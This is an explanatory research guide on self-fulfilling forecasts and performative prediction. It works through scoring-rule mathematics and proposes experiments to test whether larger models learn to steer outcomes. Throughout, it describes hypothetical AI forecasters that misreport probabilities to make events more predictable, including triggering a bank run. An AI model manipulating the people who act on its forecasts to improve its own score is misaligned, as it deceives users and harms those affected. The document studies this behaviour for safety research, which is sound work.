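# How to test whether scaling moves forecasters toward self-fulfilling predictions

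## What a self-fulfilling forecast is and how forecasts are scored

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that helps bring about the event it describes. Suppose a rating agency announces that a manufacturer has a 30% chance of defaulting on its debts within the year. In response, some banks raise the interest rate on the company's next loan, and others decline to renew an old one. The company then has less cash to repay its debts, so the announcement has made default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) describes the same loop for an individual borrower. A bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

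The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it was about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this history in their 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the 2020 paper. They also describe self-negating forecasts, the opposite of self-fulfilling ones. For example, when a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers take that road and fill it up.

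In AI safety, concern about self-fulfilling forecasts has focused on "oracles", systems that only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that a powerful system limited to answering questions can still affect the world through its answers. If an oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the share and make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered the worst questions to be those where giving an answer is enough to make an unlikely outcome likely. Testing whether trained forecasters come to exploit this as they grow more capable requires a precise account of which forecast is accurate and which one scores best.

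### Scoring rules

Let y be 1 if the company defaults and 0 if it does not, and let p be the announced probability of default. The Brier loss is (y − p)², and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is log p after a default and log(1 − p) otherwise, and higher is better. Developers train large language models to minimize the negative of the log score, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

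Both are strictly proper scoring rules. A forecaster who believes the true probability is q gets the best expected score by reporting q, and by no other report. When the forecast has no effect on the event, one line of algebra for each rule shows why:

- Brier: the expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q.
- Log: the expected score q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p) has slope (q − p) / [p(1 − p)], which is zero only at p = q.

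Both lines hold only if q stays fixed when p changes. The Brier line also includes the term q(1 − q), which is the expected loss that remains when the forecaster reports p = q. It is 0.25 for an event at even odds, 0.09 for one at 90%, and 0 for a certain one. A forecaster can reduce this term only if it can influence the event, by making the outcome more predictable.

### When the forecast moves the event

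The influence function f gives the true probability of the event once the forecast p is public, q = f(p). If the lenders' reactions produce f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p, raising the announced risk by ten percentage points raises the true risk by two and a half.

A fixed point is a forecast that is still accurate after its announcement, f(p) = p. Here it is 30%. In reply to Morgenstern, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous. An unbroken curve drawn from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p. If the absolute slope of f always stays below one by some margin, the curve meets the diagonal only once.

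The score optimum is the forecast with the best expected score once its own effect counts. In this example it lies elsewhere.

| Announced chance of default | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32.5% | 0.225 |
| 30% (fixed point) | 30% | 0.210 |
| 20% (score optimum) | 27.5% | 0.205 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.210 |

Announcing 20% understates the risk by 7.5 points but still scores better than the accurate forecast, which is the fixed point. Even announcing 10%, which is wrong by 15 points, scores as well as the accurate forecast. The influence gain is the difference in score between the fixed point and the score optimum, which is 0.005 here.

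Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide this kind of performance into learning, which is predicting the world well as it stands, and steering, which is moving the world to where prediction is easier. In the table's example, if the risk had stayed at 30%, lowering the forecast to 20% would have raised the expected loss from 0.210 to 0.220. But the lenders relax and the risk falls to 27.5%. This steering effect lowers the loss by 0.015, to 0.205, so the misreport scores better than the original forecast.

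An announced forecast can be thought of as a bet. After announcing 20%, the forecaster loses 0.04 if the company survives and 0.64 if it defaults, so it now has a stake in survival, which a lower announcement makes more likely. The direction of this effect depends on where the company started. With the same slope but a fixed point of 70%, the forecaster gets its best score by announcing 80%, which pushes a struggling company further toward default.

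Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, states the general point, that strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the distribution of outcomes is more extreme. This holds as it stands for rules that treat the outcomes symmetrically, such as Brier and log. An asymmetric rule may favour one particular outcome instead. Hudson's example of the harm is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality exceeds 70%. Some of them have a 90% chance of dying without the care and 20% with it. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, just low enough to withhold the care, and it produces the most deaths. (The influence function jumps at the threshold, so no fixed point exists at all.)

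When a forecast is self-negating, the misreport can change sign. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and direct help to them. Suppose the accurate forecast of dropping out is 30%, and each extra ten points of forecast brings enough help to cut the risk by 2.5 points. The forecast with the best expected score is then about 33%, and it lowers the true risk to about 29%. The forecaster again steers the outcome toward certainty, but this time by overstating the risk. We can therefore infer little about steering from the direction of an error unless we know the sign of the slope.

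The general framework comes from Perdomo and colleagues, in which deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ). A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one induces, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is scored on the data it induces itself. For a single forecast under a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable forecasts are the fixed points, and the performatively optimal forecast is the score optimum. One of their first examples is a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. If the chance of heads is ½ + μ when the forecast is even odds, and the influence function has slope ε, the stable forecast lies μ/(1 − ε) away from one-half and the optimal one μ/(1 − 2ε). The manufacturer example is this coin with μ = −0.15 and ε = 0.25, which again gives a stable forecast of 30% and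 an optimal one of 20%.

A forecaster can confirm that it has reached a stable point from the data its own forecasts produce. But Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that confirming an optimum requires knowing how the world would have responded to other forecasts.

### How far the score optimum strays from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues worked out what a forecaster would report if it knew f and maximised its expected score. Most of their results for two outcomes follow from one expression. Every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve G, where G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. Its slope, g(p), is the stake described above: the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not. When the forecaster raises its report slightly, its expected score changes at the rate

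g′(p) · (f(p) − p) + f′(p) · g(p).

The first term is the forecaster's gain from moving the report toward the truth, and the second is the gain from influencing the event. The two terms cancel at any score-maximizing report strictly between 0 and 1.

At a fixed point the first term is zero, so a fixed point can be optimal only if the second term is also zero. That requires either that the forecast has no marginal effect on the event at that point, or that the forecaster's score is the same whether or not the event happens, which under the Brier and log scores is true only at a forecast of 50%. Either would be a coincidence, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the influence function is smooth and is drawn at random from a distribution that gives no particular value or slope positive probability, then an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point with probability zero.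 A fixed point at 0 or 1 can still be optimal, since a forecast of certain default that makes default certain is accurate and earns a perfect score.

How large is the error? Setting the expression to zero and rearranging gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p) / g′(p),

that is, the strength of the influence times the stake, divided by how sharply the rule punishes misreporting. For the Brier loss this comes to the slope of f times the distance of the report from one-half (0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 for the manufacturer), so the error can never exceed half the steepest slope. The log score has a tighter ceiling, about 0.22 times the slope. The general theorem turns the equation into an upper bound, which also covers reports of 0 or 1 and any number of outcomes. Weak influence therefore means small errors.

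A second bound limits the distance from the score optimum to the fixed point. If the slope never exceeds some L below one, that distance is at most the error divided by 1 − L. The bound is useless when L is close to one, and the paper shows that no better bound is available. For every strictly proper rule, it constructs a world where the only fixed point lies near one end of the scale and the score optimum lies near the other, even though the optimal report is almost accurate. An experiment that measured only accuracy would miss this steering.

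With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can in theory make the error as small as one likes. The error depends on the ratio g/g′, and if g(p) = e^(Kp), that ratio is 1/K at every p, so a larger K means a smaller error. To choose K, the designer needs to know only an upper limit on the slope of f. But the resulting penalties are very uneven. Limiting the manufacturer's forecaster to an error of one percentage point takes K = 25, and the rule then penalizes a small misreport near 75% roughly 270,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 25%. Training on such a rule would give a model little incentive to be accurate when probabilities are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small error has the same defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

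With three outcomes, say repayment, restructuring and default, the trick fails completely. G can be pictured as a bowl over a triangle whose corners are the three certainties, with contour lines joining points where honest reports have equal expected scores. The expected score of a given report depends on how far the truth lies uphill or downhill of it, so a gap between report and truth that runs along the contour loses almost no score. The proof constructs a case in which moving the report along a contour pushes the true distribution uphill, so the misreport loses little score and the push raises it. This can't happen with two outcomes, because there is no sideways direction in which to move the report. Every convex bowl over a triangle has contours, so every proper rule has this problem. When influence is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee still grows at least in proportion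 to that influence. The same holds for any larger number of outcomes.

Even if a scoring rule could secure accuracy, accuracy alone would not always determine the forecast, because some influence functions have several fixed points. In a bank run, for example, a forecast of calm and a forecast of panic can each bring about the outcome it predicts. Because G is convex, a score-maximiser choosing among honest forecasts picks either the lowest or the highest fixed point. The exponential rule is worse than Brier here because its G increases as the probability goes from 0 to 1, so the forecaster always prefers the fixed point at which the event is most likely, whatever the event is.

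### Two uses of "self-fulfilling"

The phrase "self-fulfilling prediction" has two meanings in the literature. Oesterheld and colleagues define it as a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after it is announced. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses the same definition and treats the push toward a predictable world as a further danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses the phrase for manipulation, in which an oracle picks the phrasing that will make its own answer come true. A forecast can fit one meaning without the other. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is a fixed point, but it doesn't influence anything. The 80% forecast for the struggling company makes default more likely but is inaccurate, so it is not a fixed point. From here on, a self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that makes the event it names more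 likely, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

"Honest" also needs a careful definition, because a forecaster could instead report what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once a prediction was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and the only correct public forecast for that company was the fixed point, 10.5. The network received feedback only in episodes where nobody saw its answer, so it learned to predict profits without a public forecast, and its forecasts were wrong whenever anyone read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted this because a forecaster that is not scored on forecasts people read has no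 reason to manipulate its readers. Oesterheld and colleagues instead use the fixed point as their standard of honesty, because people who act on a forecast need it to hold after they have read it.

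## Stating the rival hypotheses before the experiment

The claim that capability drives forecasters toward manipulation is too vague for data to refute. An experiment can test a narrower version by holding the training method, data and influence function fixed, varying model size, and measuring what fraction of the influence gain each model captures. In the manufacturer's case, a forecaster that announces 30% captures none of the gain, and one that announces 20% captures all of it.

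The share of the influence gain that a model captures can mislead on its own. A badly calibrated model that announces 25% has an expected loss of 0.20625, so it captures 75% of the gain by accident. The experimenter therefore needs a no-influence control, a copy of the environment where the honest answer is still 30% but the forecast doesn't affect the company's risk. The badly calibrated model announces 25% there too, while a model that steers announces 30% in the control and a lower figure when lenders react. If the capability claim is right, the share should rise with model size, with no matching shift in the control.

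The control needs a target whose distribution does not depend on the forecast, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls "forecast-invariant". Conditional questions can supply such a target, for example by asking how likely default is if the banks renew their loans. But if people use the conditional forecasts to choose what to do, the forecaster can still gain by steering their choice. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. By reporting 20% for the better action, the forecaster gets the worse one chosen and raises its own expected log score from −0.69 to −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. So nobody should act on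 the forecasts in the control.

### Why a more capable forecaster might steer

Hudson lists four ways that steering could arise even if developers never deliberately train a model on the effects of its forecasts.

**Search.** A model may consider several possible reports, estimate the expected score of each and give the one with the highest, because its developers designed it to or because it learned to. In the manufacturer's case, the model must estimate how lenders will react to each report, and a more capable model should do this better.

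**Selection outside gradient descent.** In population-based training, developers train many forecasters in parallel and repeatedly replace the worst with copies of the best. Economic competition can have a similar effect. If one rating agency habitually announces 20% and another 30%, the agency that announces 20% builds the better record and wins clients, even if nobody at either agency knows why.

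**Generalisation from historical data.** A model may learn from past events and then make forecasts that people act on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that historical data give a model no incentive either to allow for its forecasts' influence or to ignore it. The model's forecasts never affected the training outcomes, so allowing for their influence did not improve its training accuracy. It did not reduce accuracy either, because the data contain no case in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome and didn't. The data probably contain people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and a model that has learned this reasoning could apply it to itself.

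A simple example of training without gradients is a random search that tries many parameter settings and keeps the one with the best score. If some settings produce forecasts that raise the score by influencing the outcome, the search will favour those settings.

Capability is central only to search and generalisation, since both need a model that understands how people respond to its forecasts. Selection and gradient-free training can favour steering even in a model too small to represent its readers. If a slow selection process (an "outer loop") produces steering in a small model, we learn about the selection process but very little about scale.

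Hubinger and colleagues think a model could plausibly try to maximise predictive accuracy, and that this would be dangerous, but they don't assume that models generally do so.

### Why it might only become more accurate

When a model trains on events it cannot affect, the influence function is flat and a strictly proper scoring rule rewards only accuracy. A larger model may fit those events better, but its training never rewarded it for influencing them.

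Some training methods don't reward steering, even when forecasts do move events. Stop-gradient training adjusts a forecast toward the observed outcome as if the forecast had no effect on that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average adjustment is proportional to g′(p) · (f(p) − p), the earlier expression without its influence term. At the manufacturer's fixed point of 30%, the average adjustment is zero, and at 20% it pushes the forecast back up. Policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that makes higher-scoring reports more likely regardless of why they scored well, keeps both terms, so at 30% it pushes the forecast down.

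Oesterheld and colleagues describe one way a model trained on historical data might handle its first influential forecast. The model adjusts its forecast to match its picture of the world, but that picture changes with the forecast, so the two agree only at a fixed point. On this account, a more capable model finds the fixed point more precisely, and its share of the influence gain stays near zero.

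They offer this as a possibility rather than a theorem about trained networks, and warn that a model trained under the right incentives may still pursue a different objective on new predictions. So the disagreement is mostly about generalisation, which the mathematics of scoring rules can't settle. An experiment that measured steering only during stop-gradient training wouldn't fairly test the capability claim, because the training corrects the behaviour. The experimenter should also train models where their forecasts have no effect, then test them where their forecasts do have an effect.

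### Self-fulfilling forecasts without an aim

A forecaster can also drift into self-fulfilling beliefs through feedback alone. In one argument from online discussions of AI safety, a forecaster predicts one of two outcomes, A or B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The forecaster assumes that its predictions don't affect the outcome, so it estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts each at that rate. If it starts by predicting B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it predicts B slightly more often, which makes B more common still. If it used only the latest round of data for each estimate, the frequency of A would halve about every 69 rounds. Eventually it would predict B almost every time, even though it never compared the scores of two forecasts.

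The forum essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a similar drift through repeated use. Operators keep asking the same question, and each new forecast accounts for how people will respond to the previous one. Suppose the manufacturer's forecaster starts at 50%. The lenders' response to that forecast puts the risk at 35%, so the forecaster announces 35%, and the risk falls to about 31%. Within a few more rounds, the forecast settles at 30%.

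When there are several fixed points, the starting point can determine which one the forecaster reaches. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeating the process above leads to 10% from a start just below 60%, and to 90% from a start just above it. A forecaster that started at 65% would therefore reach 90% and help to cause a bank run, although its expected Brier loss would be the same at 10%, namely 0.09.

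This kind of drift matters for safety, but it is not evidence that a model is pursuing its score. In the world of A and B, drift and steering both end with the model always predicting B, so the final forecast can't distinguish them. They end at different forecasts in the manufacturer example, where drift stops at 30% and steering continues to 20%. Even there, if every model stopped after the same number of updates, a larger model might learn faster and drift further, so forecasts could vary with size without any steering.

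### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Suppose a small model announces 30% for the manufacturer and shows no sign of steering. To say what that means, we need a distinction drawn by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive for a behaviour is:

- **present** if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance
- **revealed** if the learner would pick up the behaviour at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and training experience
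- **pursued** if the learner actually does it.

An incentive is hidden if it is present but not revealed. For example, a model could score better by overfitting to its test data, but developers normally keep that data away from it.

There is an incentive to steer whenever the influence gain is above zero. Whether that incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm. The share of influence gain, checked against the control, measures how far the model acts on the incentive.

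The small model's 30% forecast therefore has at least two explanations, which the forecast alone can't distinguish. The incentive may be hidden, in which case a model a thousand times larger would also announce 30%. Or the incentive may be revealed, but the small model lacks the capacity or experience to act on it. Krueger and colleagues add that a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive by chance, or because other incentives dominate. A weak forecaster probably gains more from fixing its ordinary mistakes than from influencing the outcome. In the no-influence control, a ten-point error worsens the score by 0.01, twice the manufacturer's entire influence gain. If the slope of the influence function were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the influence gain would be only 0.0005, and a small model could easily miss it.

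Krueger and colleagues handled this ambiguity with tests so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any revealed incentive. This is a good way to compare algorithms, but a test that the smallest model can master cannot show an effect of scale. Testing scale requires a harder environment and models of several sizes. If the larger models steer under the same training method but the small one does not, the method revealed the incentive and the small model had not learned to act on it.

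A run of null results is harder to interpret, because steering might begin just above the largest size tested. A useful check is to train a model of the same size in the same environment with policy gradients. If that model learns to steer, lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the null results.

### Three senses of capability

Model size is a stand-in for capability, which here covers three abilities that might not grow together.

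Forecasting skill is accuracy on events that the forecast can't affect, and the no-influence control measures it directly. Knowledge of one's own influence means knowing f. If asked what the manufacturer's risk would be after an announcement of 20%, the model should answer 27.5%. Search is the ability to find a better-scoring report. If given f and the Brier rule and asked which report scores best, the model should be able to work out that it is 20%. An experimenter can ask a language model both questions to help interpret an honest forecast. If the model answers both correctly and still announces the honest 30%, it could have steered but didn't. If it gets either wrong, its honesty may only reflect a lack of ability.

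General capability doesn't even guarantee forecasting skill. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast simulated strategy games and compared the results with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions scored with the Brier rule, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy across 27 models. They did worse when forecasting a whole distribution of values at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42 across 28 models. They extended growth trends too far, so their upper estimates were much too high when growth broke down. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics, but +0.61 on series with linear growth and similar crashes.

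None of these forecasts could affect the outcomes. Errors can therefore grow with capability, and in a consistent direction, without any steering. Without a no-influence control, a researcher could easily mistake such a trend for steering. Merrill and colleagues also found that size and post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant) each contributed to the problem in Llama 3.1 models, so comparing a small raw model with a large assistant would not separate the two effects.

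A model can also fail to use what it has learned. When Merrill and colleagues asked directly about episodes of hyperinflation, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. But telling the models what the series was did not weaken the inverse trend on those episodes. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still followed the price trend and gave median forecasts roughly seven million times too high. A model could likewise have learned that its forecast affects an event and still not use that fact.

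### Five hypotheses and their predictions

The table shows the share of influence gain that each hypothesis predicts as models grow. The first four hypotheses are in their strong form, in which the same pattern holds under every learning algorithm. All five predict no corresponding shift in the no-influence control.

| Hypothesis | Larger models, stop-gradient training | Larger models, policy-gradient training or an outer loop | Effect of stronger influence |
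|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of scale | Share stays level | Share stays level, possibly above zero | Any change is the same at every size |
| Gradual rise | Share rises steadily | Share rises steadily | Rise is visible at smaller sizes |
| Threshold | Share stays near zero, then jumps | Share stays near zero, then jumps | Jump comes at a smaller size |
| Decline with scale | Share falls | Share falls | Fall is easier to detect |
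| Depends on the algorithm | Share stays near zero | Share is above zero and may change with size | Steering grows only in this second group |

A gradual rise would make sense if each improvement in a model's knowledge of its readers let it capture a little more of the gain from steering them. A threshold is more likely if steering requires both search and knowledge of the model's influence, since either alone may achieve nothing. Krueger and colleagues found a hint of a threshold in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training produced extra shift only in learners with accuracy above 60%. But that threshold is in accuracy, and they did not vary model size.

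Measured steering could decline with scale because larger models generalise honest reporting more reliably. It could also decline because small models make more errors that happen to look like steering. In that case, the same errors should also become less frequent in the control as models get larger.

The algorithm hypothesis has the strongest theoretical support for behaviour during training, because Oesterheld and colleagues derived which updates include the gain from influence. It can also be true if steering rises with scale, or appears past a threshold, among models trained with policy gradients. If steering grew with scale after stop-gradient training and did not appear in the control, that would count against the algorithm hypothesis and be the best evidence for the broad capability claim. New settings are the place to look for such steering, because training no longer corrects the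 forecasts there.

The experimenter has to decide in advance how large a change would matter, or none of these predictions can clearly fail. Suppose the experimenter chooses a rise of ten percentage points in the share between the smallest and largest models. An estimated rise of two points, give or take three, would then count against a gradual rise over that range of sizes. If the margin were thirty points instead, the same estimate would leave the question open.

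## Building a small environment in which forecasts change outcomes

A test environment needs a question, a forecaster that announces a probability, an influence function that turns the announcement into the event's true probability, and a random draw that decides whether the event happens. Because the experimenter writes the influence function, they know which forecast is honest and which one scores best, something nobody knows when forecasts influence real lenders or voters. The forecaster sees only the question, its own announcement, the outcome and its score, so it has to discover its influence from these.

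The manufacturer's influence function had a fixed slope of 0.25. An experiment needs an adjustable slope, so that the experimenter can strengthen, reverse or remove the influence without changing the honest answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a website announces the chance that a crowdfunded film will reach its target, and people read the forecast before deciding whether to contribute. Let the influence function be

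f(p) = 0.6 + s(p − 0.6).

Each percentage point that the announcement is above 60% attracts enough extra backers to raise the true chance by s points. An announcement of 60% is accurate whatever the value of s, so 60% is always a fixed point.

To find the score optimum, write d for the distance p − 0.6. The expected Brier loss has two parts:

- Inaccuracy costs (p − f)² = (1 − s)²d².
- The remaining unpredictability costs f(1 − f) = (0.6 + sd)(0.4 − sd) = 0.24 − 0.2sd − s²d².

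Their sum is

expected loss = 0.24 − 0.2sd + (1 − 2s)d².

At the honest forecast, d is zero and the loss is 0.24. The term −0.2sd is the reward for pushing the film's chances away from even odds. When s is below one-half, the last term is positive and grows as the forecast moves away from 60%, so the loss is lowest where its slope is zero, at d = 0.1s / (1 − 2s).

With s = 0.3, d = 0.075 and the score optimum is 0.675. The true chance is then 62.25% and the expected loss is 0.23775. The influence gain is 0.00225, less than 1% of the honest forecaster's loss. A single forecast of 60% loses 0.16 if the film reaches its target and 0.36 if it does not, so random variation in outcomes obscures the gain in any one round, and a learner needs a great many rounds to detect it.

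With s = 0.8, the formula for the valley no longer applies. The last term is now −0.6d², which turns the curve into a hill, so the lowest losses are at the two ends of the scale. A forecast of 100% produces a true chance of 92% and a loss of 0.08, and a forecast of 0% produces a true chance of 12% and a loss of 0.12. The score optimum is therefore 100%, with an influence gain of 0.16, about 70 times the gain at s = 0.3. The forecast of 0% is a local optimum, which means it beats every nearby forecast but not 100%. The top of the hill is at about 47%, so a learner that improves its score in small steps would end at 100% if it started above that point and at 0% if it started below it.

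The change between these two cases is abrupt. The optimum rises from 80% at s = 0.4 to 100% at s = 0.444. The gain is 0.008 at s = 0.4, 0.04 at s = 0.5 and 0.10 at s = 0.65. An experiment limited to slopes of 0.3 or less would offer almost no reward for steering, so honest forecasts there would be little evidence of what the same model would do for a larger reward.

The inaccuracy of the best forecast instead rises and then falls as s increases. It is about 5 points at s = 0.3, peaks at 22 points at s = 0.444, and falls to 8 points at s = 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar decline at high slopes in their two-outcome calculations. Strong influence brings the event's probability close to whatever the forecaster announces, and the forecaster can't announce more than 100%.

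Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analysed the same influence function under the name "drift" and added an audit that penalises reports far from the honest answer. If the penalty is the squared distance from 60%, the optimal report at s = 0.3 falls from 67.5% to about 62.1%. No finite penalty brings it back to exactly 60%. Chan notes that it is unclear how anyone would impose such an audit on an algorithmic forecaster, partly because the auditor would need to know the right answer. In a simulation the experimenter does know it, and so can use the penalty to weaken the incentive without changing the influence.

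### The share of influence gain

The main outcome measure is the share of influence gain:

share = (loss at the fixed point − loss of the forecaster's report) / influence gain.

Because the experimenter knows f, they can calculate each report's expected loss directly instead of averaging over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

The share of the possible loss reduction that a forecaster has achieved differs from the share of the distance it has moved toward the optimum. With s = 0.8, a report of 80% is halfway between the fixed point and the optimum. The true chance is then 76% and the loss is 0.184, which is 0.056 lower than at the fixed point. The largest possible reduction is 0.16, so the forecaster has achieved 35% of it. With s = 0.3, the halfway report is 63.75% and achieves 75% of the possible reduction. The two differ because most of the reduction comes early in the move when the loss curve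 is a valley, as it is at s = 0.3, and late when the curve is a hill, as it is at s = 0.8.

A high share also doesn't show which way the forecaster steered the outcome. With s = 0.8, a forecast of 0% has a share of 75%, even though it leaves the film with only a 12% chance. The experimenter should therefore publish the forecasts and the resulting true probabilities next to the share.

Ordinary errors can distort the measure badly when the gain is small. Suppose a forecaster has no tendency to steer but is equally likely to miss 60% by five points in either direction. With s = 0.3, its reports of 65% have a share of 89% and its reports of 55% have a share of −178%, for an average of −44%. With s = 0.8, the same errors give an average share of about 1%.

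Large errors cause the opposite problem under strong influence. A forecaster that picks its report at random between 0 and 100% has an expected loss of 0.20 at s = 0.8, which is a share of 25%. The share is positive because extreme reports, whether high or low, reduce the expected loss. If a small model guessed almost at random and a large one was honest, the share would fall with scale even though neither model steered.

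### Two controls

The no-influence control sets s to zero, so the film's chance stays at 60% and the expected loss is 0.24 + d². A forecast of 100% now has an expected loss of 0.40 instead of 0.08. Everything else should match the influential version, including the question's wording, the number of rounds and the amount of training.

The experimenter can also use the control to correct the share. They calculate the share that the forecaster's reports from the control would have had in the influential version, then subtract it from the share the forecaster achieved there. The random guesser then scores zero, as does a forecaster that announces 65% in both versions.

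Overconfidence is another explanation that this correction may not rule out. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too far from even odds, and when influence is self-fulfilling, the best-scoring forecasts also lie away from even odds. The subtraction would not remove the overconfidence if it appeared only in the influential version, perhaps because training there was less stable.

A self-negating version separates steering from overconfidence. Suppose that potential backers who read a high forecast decide the film doesn't need their money, so that s = −0.5. The expected loss becomes 0.24 + 0.1d + 2d², which is lowest at d = −0.025. The forecast with the best expected score is now 57.5%, which raises the true chance to 61.25%. A forecaster that steers would therefore announce less than 60%, while an overconfident one would still announce more. The table compares an overconfident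 forecaster that always announces 70% with the other two.

| Version | s | Honest forecast | Score optimum | Overconfident forecast | Influence gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | 60% | 60% | 70% | 0 |
| Weak, self-fulfilling | 0.3 | 60% | 67.5% | 70% | 0.00225 |
| Strong, self-fulfilling | 0.8 | 60% | 100% | 70% | 0.16 |
| Self-negating | −0.5 | 60% | 57.5% | 70% | 0.00125 |

This control is weak because the gain from steering is tiny. A forecaster that steers at s = 0.8 might miss an incentive of 0.00125, so an honest forecast in the self-negating version would not rule out steering. Making s more negative helps little, and s cannot go below −2/3, because the formula would then give a forecast of 0% a true chance above 100%. Even with the most favourable fixed point, at about 74%, the gain from a self-negating straight-line function never exceeds roughly 0.004.

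A curved function gives a larger influence gain. Chan models a case called "reversion", in which extreme forecasts push an event back toward even odds. For example, when pollsters call an election nearly certain, some of the favourite's supporters stay at home. The true chance is b + 4(p − ½)²(½ − b), where p is the announced forecast and b is the favourite's chance if the announcement is 50%. With b = 90%, the fixed point is about 77.7% and the score optimum is about 70.3%. Announcing the score optimum raises the favourite's true chance to 83.4%. The influence gain is 0.018, around 14 times that of the film's self-negating version. An experimenter could pair this election with a self-fulfilling one that has the same honest answer and a similar gain.

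### Thresholds and multiple fixed points

Real responses to forecasts often have thresholds, and a sharp threshold can remove the fixed point, which leaves the share of influence gain without a baseline. This happens in Hudson's hospital example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a similar case, in which policymakers prevent a wave of Covid-19 infections whenever its forecast probability exceeds 50%. Replacing the threshold with a steep continuous curve restores a fixed point.

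Several fixed points create a different difficulty, which Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run illustrates. A newspaper announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The slope of f is 0.4 at 0.1, so a small error there shrinks by more than half with each new forecast. At 0.6 the slope is about 1.2, so small errors grow.

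If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 20% and repeatedly updates it honestly, the forecast falls to 15.8%, then 12.9%, 11.3% and 10.6%, and settles at 10%, where the expected loss is 0.09. If it instead announced a run with certainty, the true probability would be 94.6% and the expected loss only 0.054. An honest forecast of 90% scores no better than an honest forecast of 10%, so the newspaper gains from causing a panic only by announcing a higher probability than the honest forecast.

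In this world, we can distinguish a forecaster that makes small improvements from one that searches more widely. A newspaper that started at 10% and improved its score through small adjustments would stop at about 3%, where the loss is 0.078. That captures a third of the gain over the honest 10% and makes a run slightly less likely. To reach 100%, the newspaper would have to pass through forecasts near 50%, where the loss is about 0.25, or work out in advance how readers would respond to a forecast it had never made. If only larger models announced a certain run, that would suggest search, provided that small and large models had tried equally varied forecasts.

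The experimenter must also choose the baseline before seeing the results, because the influence gain is 0.036 when measured from 10% but 0.186 when measured from the unstable fixed point at 60%. A model that moved from 60% to 10% would achieve most of the 0.186 gain simply by exchanging one honest forecast for another.

### More than two outcomes

Two outcomes suit a first experiment because additional outcomes make the problem harder for a small model. To measure how far the score optimum is from the fixed point when there are more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated worlds with five outcomes under the Brier rule. For each world, they drew five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome the forecaster might announce with certainty. A forecast divided among the outcomes produced the corresponding mixture of those distributions. They then calculated the fixed point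 and the score optimum. They dropped 52 of the 1,000 worlds because the calculation took longer than two minutes, leaving 948.

The score-maximising report lay on average 0.100 from the truth and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Shifting about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.100, and shifting about eleven produces 0.152. Both distances varied widely across worlds. The distance from the truth had a median of 0.076 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of worlds. The distance from the fixed point had a median of 0.092 and was above 0.210 in a quarter of worlds. If the 52 abandoned worlds were unusual, including them would shift these figures somewhat.

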